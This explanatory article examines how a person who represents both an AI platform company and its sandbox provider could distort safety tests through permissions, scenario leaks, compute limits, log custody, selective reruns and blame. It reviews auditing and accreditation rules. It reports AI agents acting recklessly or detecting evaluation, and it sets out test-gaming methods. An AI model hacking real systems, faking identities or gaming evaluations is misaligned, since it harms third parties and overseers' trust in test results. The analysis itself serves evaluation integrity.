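# Independence of AI safety tests when one person represents both the tested platform and the sandbox provider

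## Who takes part in a commissioned AI safety test, and what is a shared representative?

An AI safety test checks whether an AI system behaves in ways that could do harm, such as giving out dangerous information or taking actions that its users never authorised. A commissioned test is one that somebody orders and pays for, usually from outside specialists and often so that customers or regulators can rely on the result. Testers commonly run the system in a sandbox, a controlled and monitored environment that contains any harm.

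Readers of a test report usually ask whether the tester is independent of the company that makes the system. The sandbox also affects the result, and a different company may supply it. A problem arises when one person, called a shared representative, has the legal power to act for both the system's maker and the sandbox's supplier.

### The roles in a test

A commissioned test involves five roles. The platform company makes or runs the tested platform, which is the AI product or agent system being tested for safety. (An agent system is software in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, a database or an email account.) The commissioner orders the test and pays for it. The tester designs the test, runs it and reports the result. The sandbox provider supplies and operates the test environment. The publisher decides how much of the report outside readers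 can see.

One body can hold several of these roles and, in the simplest case, holds them all. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to AI safety evaluation, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), assumes that companies normally evaluate their own systems, with the people who build or supply a system doing most of the evaluation work. It recommends adding experts who have no direct part in the system, from inside or outside the company, to make the evaluation more objective and the resulting advice more independent. It describes evaluation by outside organisations as a useful complement that is still spreading, and cites accounting as a field where outside audits are long established.

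Singapore divides the roles differently. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (IMDA, 2025) describes a programme in which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation match companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. A pilot between February and May 2025 paired 17 companies with 16 testers. The testing firm always runs the test. The organisers don't supply a software environment and expect the company or the tester to use its own, so one of those two also becomes the sandbox provider. Only the company and the tester see the results unless they agree otherwise, although participants publish limited details of their methods. The tester may charge a fee, and IMDA was working towards paying part of it through the company under test.

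"Sandbox" in the Singapore programme's name means a scheme for bringing companies and testers together, while the sense that matters for a shared representative is a technical environment. The scheme has no obvious role for a separate company whose business is hosting the test, and when such a company takes part, readers have one more relationship to check.

### First-, second- and third-party assessment

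*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary for who tests whom. It defines the terms for testing, inspection and certification, and classifies assessments by the relation between the assessor and the thing assessed.

In a first-party assessment, the performer is the person or organisation that provides the object, such as a developer testing its own model. ISO/IEC's examples also include designers, owners, investors and advertisers. In a second-party assessment, the performer has a user's interest in the object, as does a buyer, a consumer organisation or a regulator protecting the public. In a third-party assessment, the performer is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

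The labels don't depend on who signed which contract, and ISO/IEC warn readers not to confuse them with the parties to a contract. In contract law a third party is someone outside the agreement, whereas a third-party tester has normally signed a contract with the company that pays it. Work by a consultant from another firm is still first-party if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control.

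Japan AISI uses "third party" more loosely, for any evaluating organisation other than one's own. The controlled consultant could therefore count as a third party under the Japanese guide and as a first party under the international standard. A reader who sees "third-party tested" on a product page learns little from it without knowing which meaning the company intended.

ISO/IEC also distinguish independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A tester can have one without the other. An employee may judge an employer's product honestly, and a tester who answers to nobody may still want a particular result. An outsider can look for a line of authority in documents, which is harder to do for a state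 of mind.

### What a sandbox consists of

In computer security, a sandbox is a set of limits on what an untrusted program may reach. AI researchers use the word more widely, for simulators, digital replicas of machines and supervised trials. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a definition that covers all of these: a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping evidence. They write a sandbox as a list of eight parts:

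S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

Their worked example is a warehouse robot on a test stand that connects real hardware to simulated surroundings. The robot's control software is the system under test, U. The environment, E, consists of the warehouse model and a real gripper handling a contained load. A segmented network and a guarded work area form the boundary, B. The space of controllable inputs, C, covers where the experimenter places objects and what delays they inject. The measurement layer, M, logs forces and command times. If the gripper presses too hard, the intervention mechanism, I, trips a safety relay. The evidence bundle, A, contains the resulting traces, the software version and the gripper's calibration. The residual risk, R, includes contact with humans, which the set-up does not represent, and untested combinations of delays.

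The table below applies Singh and colleagues' model to an agent platform. They do not divide the parts among companies, so the table shows the division one would normally expect when a separate company hosts the test.

| Part | Meaning | In a test of an agent platform | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The platform, in a particular version | Platform company |
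| E | Environment model | Mock websites, files and email accounts that the agent meets | Sandbox provider |
| B | Boundary | Network isolation and access rights | Sandbox provider |
| C | Controllable inputs and disturbances | Tasks for the agent, attacks hidden in web pages | Tester, within the range that the sandbox allows |
| M | Measurement | Recording of tool calls and changes to files | Sandbox provider |
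| I | Intervention | Blocking an action, stopping the run | Sandbox provider, sometimes with the tester |
| A | Evidence | Stored logs, settings and version numbers | Sandbox provider, unless the tester keeps a separate copy |
| R | Residual risk | Whatever the test leaves uncovered or uncontained | Nobody; the tester can only describe it |

A contract can divide control differently. For example, the tester might bring its own logging software or build the mock websites. But the provider usually controls five of the eight parts (E, B, M, I and A) and sets the limits of a sixth, C. The tester mainly chooses the scenarios and interprets the evidence.

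This division matters because a sandbox result is always conditional. On the account that Singh and colleagues give, a proper result names the system, the sandbox, the interventions, the method of measurement, the scenarios that the tester actually ran and the remaining uncertainty. It also rests on six kinds of assumption:

- fidelity, or how well the environment represents the real one
- coverage, or which events the test includes
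- observability, or what the monitors can and cannot see
- containment, or how much harm is possible during the run
- transfer, or why the findings should hold outside the sandbox
- governance, or who may review the evidence and how it enters a decision

A tester can judge coverage from its own notes. Observability is harder to judge, because a tester who works only from the provider's logs cannot easily tell what those logs leave out. Even small gaps can invalidate a conclusion. In the robot example, a missing calibration file can make an otherwise complete record of forces useless as evidence that contact is safe. For agent systems, somebody has to record and keep the corresponding evidence, which includes logs of tool calls, the state of the environment and the agent's recovery from errors.

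### What a corporate representative is

Although a company is a legal person, it needs a human to sign its contracts. A corporate representative is the officer with the legal power to act for the company and bind it. East Asian company law makes this a distinct office, so the role is easier to see there than in places where several executives have authority to sign.

In Japan, the officer is the representative director. Under Japanese Law Translation's English text of the *Companies Act* (2005), a representative director may perform any act connected with the company's operations, in or out of court. The company can limit this authority internally, but it cannot enforce the limit against an outsider who dealt in good faith. If the company has a board, it consists of all the directors and appoints one or more of them as representative directors. The board supervises the representative directors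 and can remove them from that position.

South Korea has an office of the same name. Under the Commercial Act, as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the board appoints the representative director by resolution, unless the company's articles give that choice to the shareholders' meeting. A company may also require two or more representative directors to act jointly. If either of two companies requires this of a representative they share, that person cannot bind both companies alone.

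China's equivalent is the legal representative. Every Chinese company must have one, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *New company law in China 10 key changes you should know about*. Before the 2023 revision of the law, only the chairman of the board (or the sole executive director, where there was no board) or the general manager could serve. Now any director who carries out the company's affairs can as well. Under the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, the company bears the legal consequences of what the legal representative does in its name. As in Japan, internal limits on the representative's powers do not bind outsiders who acted in good faith. The representative's name appears on the business licence and in a public online register, so anyone who knows the names of two Chinese companies can check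 whether they share a representative.

### How a shared representative differs from other ties

A shared board member sits on the boards of both companies. They hear what both boards discuss and have a vote on each board, but one vote among several decides little, and an ordinary board seat does not give them the power to sign for the company. In Japan, however, every director of a company without a board represents it unless the company has designated someone else, so a person described only as "a director of both" small firms may be a shared representative.

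A shared owner holds shares in both companies. Under Chinese law, shareholders receive profits, take part in important decisions and help choose the managers, but holding shares does not in itself let a person sign a contract in the company's name. An owner with a controlling stake can usually get the representative replaced, so ownership is arguably the stronger tie in the long run. The representative has more immediate power over the company's daily business, which in a sandbox company includes how the sandbox runs.

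A parent company is a company that controls another company, its subsidiary. The National People's Congress treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person that bears its own liabilities, and a branch as part of the company that set it up. If the sandbox provider were a branch of the platform company, the platform company would be hosting the test of its own product. A subsidiary is formally separate and may have a different representative from its parent, but the parent can still direct it.

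These ties often overlap, as when a founder owns two companies and runs both, but one can exist without the other. A hired manager could represent two companies that have different owners and no shares in each other. A chart of shareholdings would then show no connection between the companies.

### The example of P, S, T and R

An example with invented companies and people helps distinguish the relationships. Its letters are only names and are unrelated to the S and R in the sandbox formula.

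Company P makes an agent platform and wants a safety test it can show to customers. It commissions Tester T and pays T under a cooperation agreement, a contract that sets the terms of access, confidentiality, payment and publication. Company S supplies and operates the sandbox. One person, R, is the corporate representative of both P and S. T has no tie to R apart from the agreement with P. R holds no office at T and owns no part of it, and T's staff have never worked for P or S.

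R can sign for P when P hires S and for S when S accepts, subject to any conditions company law places on acting for both sides. R can also instruct the staff who build the mock websites, set the access rights and store the logs. The example does not assume that R has ever misused this position, and R may well never have looked at the sandbox.

Formally, T's work looks like a third-party assessment, because P pays T but does not control it, and T has no use for the platform. S's role is harder to classify. ISO/IEC count any activity that contributes to an assessment as an assessment activity, which would seem to include running the environment and recording what happens in it. P as a company has no authority over S, which suggests that S is independent of P, but the same person exercises the authority of both, which suggests that it is not.

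A report could therefore accurately describe T as an independent tester and still omit the most important connection. T chooses the scenarios and interprets the evidence, but the tested company's representative has authority over the environment that produces the evidence and could affect what T finds without ever contacting T. The question is how far a test can count as independent when an independent tester relies on an environment under that representative's authority.

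## How could a shared representative change what a test finds?

Suppose P's platform is an agent that handles customers' email and files, and T plans to test it in 50 runs hosted by S. In each run the agent gets a task, and T counts a failure if the agent does something its user never authorised, such as forwarding a confidential file. T will report the number of failures, and S can influence that number at almost every step between the contract and the report.

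Even an unrelated provider, meaning one with no tie to P beyond the hosting contract, wants low costs, no accidents and repeat business from P. R shares these interests through S, but also benefits directly when a clean report helps P sell its platform.

A shared representative could first influence the test through the contract between the platform and the sandbox provider. The contract might let the tester inspect the sandbox's settings, for example, or take its own copy of the logs. An unrelated provider gains from promising little, because each promise adds work and liability, but the platform can push for more if it wants a convincing test. A representative who signs for both sides doesn't have to persuade anyone, and could grant the tester few rights, which would leave open most of the later opportunities to influence the test.

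### Permissions and network access

A tight access setting can hide a dangerous habit, since an agent that cannot send email cannot leak a file by email.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, shows how much a test's findings can depend on internet access. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which the testers deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. On a closed network, the agents could not have reached those people, and the runs might have looked unremarkable. AISI acknowledged that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

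An unrelated provider has a good reason to close the sandbox's network, because it would be held responsible for an accident. A shared representative has the same reason, but also has an interest in closing the network because that gives the platform fewer ways to fail. A closed network is therefore not evidence of interference by itself.

A sandbox can also differ from its description without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the AI developer ran in an environment provided by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompt stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but it did, and in three incidents Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither company noticed for months, until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. The case involved no shared representative, but it shows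 that a company ordering a test can be wrong about something as basic as whether the sandbox is connected to the internet.

### Realism of the environment

If the mock websites, mailboxes and files look fake, the agent may behave better than it would for a customer. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw a risk that the model could detect that it was being evaluated, which would weaken the results of the alignment assessment.

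The options an environment offers can also strongly affect what a test finds. *AURA-Eval* (2026) gave 20 models 1,249 situations, including pairs with the same goal in which only one version allowed a safe way to reach it. Frontier models acted unsafely in 27–40% of cases without a safe route and in 5–7% of cases with one. When the researchers removed the oversight that normally precedes an action, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. The models continued recorded agent sessions rather than working in a live sandbox, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Still, a provider could probably cut the failure rate several-fold by always including a harmless way to finish the task, and T might see nothing odd in it.

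An unrelated provider saves money by building a crude environment, and has little reason to care whether the crudeness helps or hurts the platform. R does have a reason to care, and can also learn from P's engineers which situations the agent handles badly.

### Advance sight of the scenarios

The tester has to load its scenarios into the sandbox before the runs, so the sandbox provider's staff can usually read them. If the platform's developer learns of them in time, its engineers can fix those particular cases and leave similar ones unfixed, and the platform then passes without becoming much safer.

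A study by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, gives a rough idea of how much access to the answers can raise a test score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the model Opus 4.8 Max retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The study measured coding skill, and the models found the answers during the run, so it is only a loose guide to what P would gain by seeing safety scenarios beforehand.

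An unrelated provider that passed the scenarios to P would betray T's trust and gain at most P's goodwill. R would gain a better result for P and wouldn't need to pass anything on, because R would still know, as head of P, whatever R had read as head of S. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) includes separate access rights for each party among its requirements for test environments under the EU's AI Act, but a person who heads two of the parties could hold both sets of rights.

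### Time and compute limits

S sets how long a run may last and how much memory and processing power it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which only the computing resources changed. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than under the strictest of six settings. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks with methods that needed more resources than it had before. Anthropic began investigating because its scores did not match the official leaderboard, whose sandbox provider enforced the limits more leniently.

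Time limits have a similar effect. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), extending the limit up to 32-fold closed most of the gap between Codex and Terminus-2, two programs that connect a model to its tools.

More resources raise the score in these tests of skill, but they may lower it in a safety test, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to do something wrong. Anthropic later reported that the runs in which Claude broke into real systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A one-hour limit might have ended some of them before any harm occurred.

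An unrelated sandbox provider saves money by setting tight time limits, or earns more from generous ones if it charges by the hour. A shared representative can choose whichever limit makes the platform look better. A short limit would hardly stand out, since outside evaluators typically get limited time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

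### Custody of the logs

If the sandbox provider holds the only copy of the logs, someone there can delete a record or export an incomplete set. Singh and colleagues' list of threats to a sandbox includes an insider using legitimate access to alter logs or report them selectively.

Tamper-evident logging is a weaker protection when the provider runs it. The system computes a short fingerprint, called the root hash, from all the log entries, and any later change to an entry produces a different hash. But someone who controls both the log and the published root hash can alter the log and publish a new hash to match. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance from their audit trail depends partly on who keeps the root hash.

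Missing records are hard to notice, even for a company looking for them. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. T would find missing records harder to notice because it would be working only from S's logs.

An unrelated provider might want to hide its own mistakes, such as an outage or a wrong setting. It has much less reason to hide the platform's mistakes, whereas a shared representative has reason to hide both.

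### Aborted and repeated runs

When a run crashes, someone has to decide whether to repeat it, drop it or count it. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure difficulties. Dropping runs for such reasons is reasonable as long as the decision doesn't depend on how the runs were going.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a provider that repeats a test can choose which run to report. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on coding tasks and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected.

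Suppose that P's agent fails in 5% of runs. The probability that a batch of 50 runs contains no failure is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077, or about 7.7%.

Now suppose that S declares every batch with a failure invalid, cites a technical fault and asks T to start again, up to a maximum of five batches. T reports the first clean batch. The probability of getting one is

1 − (1 − 0.077)^5 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

The result is the same if somebody runs all five batches and reports only the best. The chance of a clean report rises from one in thirteen to one in three, although the agent is no safer. With ten batches, the chance would be about 55%. A report on all 250 runs from the five batches would show 12 or 13 failures on average.

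The calculation assumes that runs are independent, so a failure in one run does not change the probability of failure in another. The true figure is lower if the same two or three tasks in a batch fail every time, because no number of repeats will then produce a clean batch. It can be higher if failures depend on conditions that vary between batches. For example, suppose the agent never fails in a random half of batches and fails in 10% of runs in the other half. The average failure rate is still 5%, but a single batch is clean about 50% of the time, and at least one of five is clean about 97% of the time.

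AI developers have used a similar strategy on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows in a simulation how a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if the weaker family's developer tests several variants privately and publishes only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before releasing the best one. Because such variants resemble one another, Yang and Chen calculate that the correction for selecting the best of 27 may be only as large as it would be for 5 to 19 independent variants.

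R has a strong reason to repeat failed batches more readily than clean ones. An unrelated provider has little reason to do this and would rather avoid repeats it cannot charge for.

### Blaming the platform or the sandbox

T can count the batches it started, so the scheme works only if T accepts S's explanation for discarding them. Such explanations are often plausible. At a 5% failure rate, a batch of 50 contains 2.5 failures on average. Under the strictest limits in Anthropic's experiment, infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of tasks, or about three in 50. Faulty tasks are also common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

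A shared representative can reverse the sandbox provider's motive when a bad result could be blamed on either company. If the companies are unrelated, the provider gains by blaming the platform, since a faulty sandbox is bad for its business, and the platform company gains by blaming the sandbox. The testers hear both sides and can weigh them. A shared representative can choose which company takes the blame. Because the report is about the platform, the representative will usually do better by blaming a sandbox fault that the provider has since repaired. The testers then hear the same account from both companies.

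Anthropic's incidents show how much an explanation can change. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the prompt had described the environment as offline and Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both operations and the model. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that Claude had acted recklessly.

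The investigators reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the behaviour of one model, Mythos 5, which stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said its first account came from a preliminary analysis, done quickly so that it could disclose the incidents, and relied too much on what Claude had said it believed.

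In the example, T would need complete transcripts and a working copy of the environment to run an experiment of this kind, and would have to get both from S. Singh and colleagues point out that without adequate records, a reviewer cannot tell whether a system recovered by itself, a supervisor rescued it, or the apparatus suppressed the failure.

### Deliberate interference, bias and deference

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends classifying threats to remotely run evaluations partly by intent. A shared representative can affect a test whether or not they intend to.

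Deliberate interference means that R, or someone acting for R, knowingly changes the test. R might tell an engineer to discard a batch or send T's scenarios to P. Deleting logs to protect the platform is nearly always deliberate interference. Such acts require instructions or access, so they may leave traces.

Unconscious bias affects people who want a certain result and believe they are judging fairly. Suppose every batch contains a genuine technical glitch, and R looks for glitches only after a failure. R would then have a true reason to discard each failed batch and would keep the clean ones without checking them, so the chance of a clean report would still be 33%. Secure logs do not prevent this. Singh and colleagues note that an honest but biased interpretation can survive technical checks on the evidence.

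Staff deference can affect a test without any action by R. S's engineers know their boss also runs the company whose product they are hosting. One of them might choose the shorter time limit, or decide not to mention that the mock mailbox looks fake, because they guess R would prefer it, and R may never hear of it. Employees of an unrelated provider also defer to their boss, but that boss has much less at stake in whether the platform passes.

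An error can have the same effect whether or not it is deliberate. In 2026 Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic's account does not suggest that anyone dismissed the warnings on purpose.

### Could the tie be harmless?

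R may only sign contracts and leave the engineering to others. R is then unlikely to choose network settings, read scenarios or touch logs, so deliberate interference and R's own bias are much less likely to affect the test. Staff can still defer to R, even if R never visits. This matters most where they have discretion, as in building the environment, discarding runs and deciding what caused a failure. R could also still influence the contract, since signing it is part of R's job.

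A stronger argument is that R's incentives favour accuracy. If the agent leaks customers' files after a test that overstated its safety, P may lose those customers and face lawsuits, so R should want S to find every failure first. R could also improve the test by giving S technical details that an outside provider would struggle to get. Companies do sometimes search thoroughly for their own failures. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched its records and publicly reported break-ins that at least two of the three affected organisations had not detected.

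However, P can benefit from both accurate private data and a clean public report. Meta could see the results of all 27 variants, while the public saw one. P's interest in accurate data therefore protects some steps of the test better than others. Narrow permissions or an unrealistic environment would also spoil the data for P, unless P tests elsewhere, so R has a reason to avoid both. But R could discard batches, blame the sandbox or withhold logs from T without reducing what P knows. P could also benefit from seeing the scenarios in advance, because it could try them, learn from the failures and fix those cases before the official runs. R may also care more about a sale this month than about a leak that might happen next year.

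The remaining defence is S's reputation. A provider that distorts tests will lose other clients if they find out, which is a serious deterrent if it has many. The deterrent works best when the distortion leaves evidence, such as deleted logs, or affects something T can inspect, such as a mock website. But if a change in resources shifts a score by a few points, the shift is within the range that Anthropic and Bjarnason et al. measured in ordinary tests, and a run that S wrongly discards looks like any other crash. Reputation therefore gives less protection against distortion through time and compute limits, aborted runs and the attribution of failures.

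Unlike an unrelated owner, R can also weigh a possible loss at S against extra sales at P. If S is small and mostly hosts P's tests, it has little outside business to lose. Fear for S's reputation is even less effective against bias and deference, because people who believe they are running a fair test do not think they have anything to hide.

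## What do established independence rules say about one person heading both companies?

S's reputation gives readers only weak protection, so they may look for rules instead. Auditing, inspection, laboratory testing, accounting and company law all have rules for people with ties to both sides. Nobody wrote these rules for hosted AI tests, and they treat P, S, T and R differently, partly because they protect different people.

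### Independence in fact and in appearance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires accountants who audit listed companies to be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if no outside interest sways their judgment, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to doubt this. Under Rule 2-01 in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, auditors are not independent if they cannot judge objectively, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they cannot.

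Appearance matters because investors can't inspect an auditor's state of mind, and an honest audit does them little good if nobody believes it. In its 2000 release on auditor independence, the SEC cited testimony by John Whitehead, a retired chairman of Goldman Sachs, that markets suffer once people doubt the integrity of financial statements.

The SEC first considers whether an auditor's relationship with a client gives them a mutual or conflicting interest, or makes the auditor check its own work, act as the client's management or advocate for the client. The SEC also bans some relationships outright. An audit firm's professional staff may not work for the client or sit on its board, and the firm may not accept a fee that depends on what it finds.

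In the example, T has the auditor's role and R holds no post there, so R's positions at P and S don't disqualify T. If S were P's auditor, R's heading both companies would disqualify S, however honest R was.

T would also have to check its business relationships, because the SEC forbids most business relationships between an auditor and a client or the client's senior officers. The client can include sister companies, so if R controlled P and S through a holding company, and both were financially material to the holding company, S would count as part of the client. Under the SEC's rules, T could still hire S's sandbox as an ordinary customer, but it could not go into business with S to sell tests.

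The SEC's rule has little bearing on who keeps the evidence. Auditors routinely work from records that the client keeps, but this is only a partial precedent for leaving logs in R's hands. A company's books are what its auditor examines, and the auditor can compare them with bank statements or letters from customers. T's test examines the platform, and S's logs may be the only evidence of what the platform did.

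A reader who learns about R may therefore trust T completely and still doubt the report. The SEC's test doesn't capture that doubt, because it concerns the auditor's capacity for objective judgment. A version suited to sandbox tests would also cover whether a reasonable reader who knew all the facts would trust the evidence. Proposals for AI audits have also mostly focused on the auditor. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs.

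### The five threats in the accountants' code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) relies more on a method than on bans. Its code, which the professional body ACCA reproduces in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), requires accountants to identify threats to their objectivity, evaluate them and address any that are too serious. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022) lists five threats: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Accountants must judge whether a threat is at an acceptable level by considering what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude.

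The code binds accountants, and R need not be one, but the same five threats arise in R's position.

A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will improperly influence someone's judgment. For example, R's stake in a clean report could influence S's decision about whether a failed batch counts.

Self-review is harder to spot. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a set of study notes, defines it as the threat that people will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment that they or their organisation made and that their present work relies on. Suppose R, as head of P, approved a design in which the agent forwards files without asking the user. If the agent then leaks a file during a run, S may have to help decide whether the design or a faulty mock mailbox was to blame, and R, as head of S, would be reviewing R's own decision.

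An advocacy threat arises when someone promotes a client's or employer's position so strongly that their objectivity suffers. R's job at P includes promoting the platform. If T and S disagree about a discarded run, T is arguing with a company whose head is also the platform's main advocate.

Familiarity means that a long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic to another party or too ready to accept its work. R works with P's engineers all the time and may believe their explanation of a crash more readily than T's.

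Intimidation is pressure, real or perceived, that deters someone from acting objectively. This threat comes mostly from R. S's engineers depend on R for their jobs, and R can decide not to commission T again and can delay T's access to the sandbox. If the sandbox provider were unrelated to P, T could fall out with P without risking its access to the evidence.

Dhillon notes in a textbook chapter on the Australian version of the code that one relationship can create several threats, and that a threat can matter because others perceive it. R's position arguably creates all five threats. The test could still have value under the code's method, because safeguards can reduce a threat to an acceptable level. For example, if another manager took over S's decisions about the test, R would no longer be reviewing R's own product design, but the engineers' fear of displeasing R would be harder to remove.

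A new section of the code on the work of outside experts takes effect on 15 December 2026. It requires accountants to consider an expert's objectivity as well as competence before using the expert's work. This section is the closest in the code to S's role. If T were an accountant and S an expert, T would have to look into R's position. But S mainly supplies an environment and records, not an expert opinion, so the section may not apply to S.

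### Inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020

ISO (2026) defines inspection as examining an item and determining whether it meets requirements, using professional judgment if necessary. Many AI safety tests would fit this definition. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for organisations that carry out inspections, used to classify them by independence as Type A, B or C. The 2026 edition has only Type A and Type non-A. Inspection bodies have three years to adopt it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, and the Irish accreditation body INAB gives March 2029 as the final deadline. Until then, readers may still see the older A, B and C classification.

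A Type A body must be independent of the parties involved. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, sets out the links that it may not have with a separate company that designs, makes, supplies or uses the inspected item:

- common owners, unless they cannot influence the outcome of an inspection
- people appointed by common owners to both boards, unless their functions have no influence on the outcome
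- a common higher level of management to which both report directly, unless this cannot influence the outcome
- any other means by which the separate company could influence the outcome, including a contract that gives it control or authority over the inspection body

R's position fits the shared-management link almost exactly. P and S both report to R, so if S were the inspection body, it could be Type A only if R had no way to influence the inspection. R's personal role would be another obstacle, because a Type A body's personnel may not be engaged in supplying the inspected item, and R supplies it as head of P.

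But T is the body that inspects, and it shares no owner, director or manager with P. Only the last item on the list could exclude T. P supplies the platform, and P's representative can change the sandbox on which T's findings depend. If that counts as a means by which P could influence the outcome, T is not a Type A body for this test, even though nobody at P or S has authority over T. An accreditation body might disagree, because the influence runs through R and S rather than directly from P. Still, of all the rules discussed here, this clause comes closest to covering a shared representative at the sandbox provider.

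A body that cannot meet the Type A conditions can work as Type non-A. It must then separate inspection from its other activities. The same person may not both supply and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme's rules allow it. The type describes a body's ties, and ISO applies the same impartiality requirements to both.

The 2026 edition also sets requirements for outside evidence. NATA's comparison shows that an inspection body must evaluate and monitor its external suppliers. Its methods must cover how it will verify the integrity of information from other parties. It must also protect its records against tampering and keep the original of any record it amends. A tester who accepted S's logs without checking them would probably not meet these requirements, even if S were unrelated to P.

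### Laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025

T might instead work as a testing laboratory. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, from ISO (2017), requires laboratories of any size to be competent and impartial but does not classify them by independence. ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's accreditation body, notes that the standard's list of terms that help explain impartiality omits "independence", although a related standard for certification bodies includes it.

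Laboratories must look continually for risks to their impartiality and show how they eliminate or minimise any they find. These risks can come from ownership, management, shared resources or contracts. A relationship is not automatically a risk, so T could use S's sandbox and keep its accreditation. But T would have to consider R's position, which it can only do if it knows that R heads both companies.

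When a laboratory uses sites or equipment outside its permanent control, it must make sure they meet the standard's requirements for facilities and equipment. ACCREDIA is stricter in its guidance for assessors. It does not accept a testing laboratory's use of equipment outside the laboratory's control, such as a customer's. It accepts shared premises if a contract reserves clearly marked areas for the laboratory.

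In the example, S could probably own the sandbox as long as T controlled it during the test. If S's staff could change settings or delete logs during the runs, ACCREDIA's objection would apply whoever headed S, and a strict assessor could reject the set-up without considering R.

The guidance is less strict about managers. ACCREDIA does not accept a company laboratory whose manager reports to the production manager. If P and S were departments of one small firm, with R in charge of the product and the head of the sandbox reporting to R, ACCREDIA would presumably reject the arrangement. But it allows senior laboratory staff to also work for another company with potentially conflicting activities in voluntary testing, provided that the laboratory manages this with a risk analysis. It does not allow this in regulated sectors such as construction products. Splitting the firm into two companies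 could therefore make the arrangement acceptable in voluntary testing, subject to a risk analysis, although R would have the same authority as before.

T must also tell its customer which laboratory activities an outside provider will perform, and get the customer's approval. The approval requirement doesn't help readers here, because T's customer is P, and R could approve the use of R's own sandbox company on P's behalf. European Accreditation's *Question on Externally provided products and services* adds that a laboratory can't claim accreditation for activities that it outsources on an ongoing basis. If S regularly carried out the runs as well as hosting them, T's accreditation would not cover that work.

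### Related parties under IAS 24

Accounting rules pose the strongest challenge to the view that a shared representative is an obvious conflict. A company's financial statements must disclose its dealings with related parties, but under paragraph 11 of IASB's *IAS 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2009), the international standard, two companies are not related parties simply because they share a director or other key manager. Key managers are the people with authority and responsibility for planning, directing and controlling a company's activities, so the exclusion covers chief executives as well as ordinary board members.

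If R is a hired manager who owns no shares in either company, having R in common therefore does not make P and S related parties. R is a related party of each company, and each must report key managers' pay, but the hosting contract between P and S needs no related-party disclosure. Even if P is S's only customer, S's economic dependence on P does not by itself make them related.

Two companies are related if one person controls one and is a key manager of the other, according to worked examples published by the IFRS Foundation. Each company must then treat the other as a related party in its own accounts. So the exclusion would no longer apply if R owned 60% of P and only managed S, or if R controlled S or both companies.

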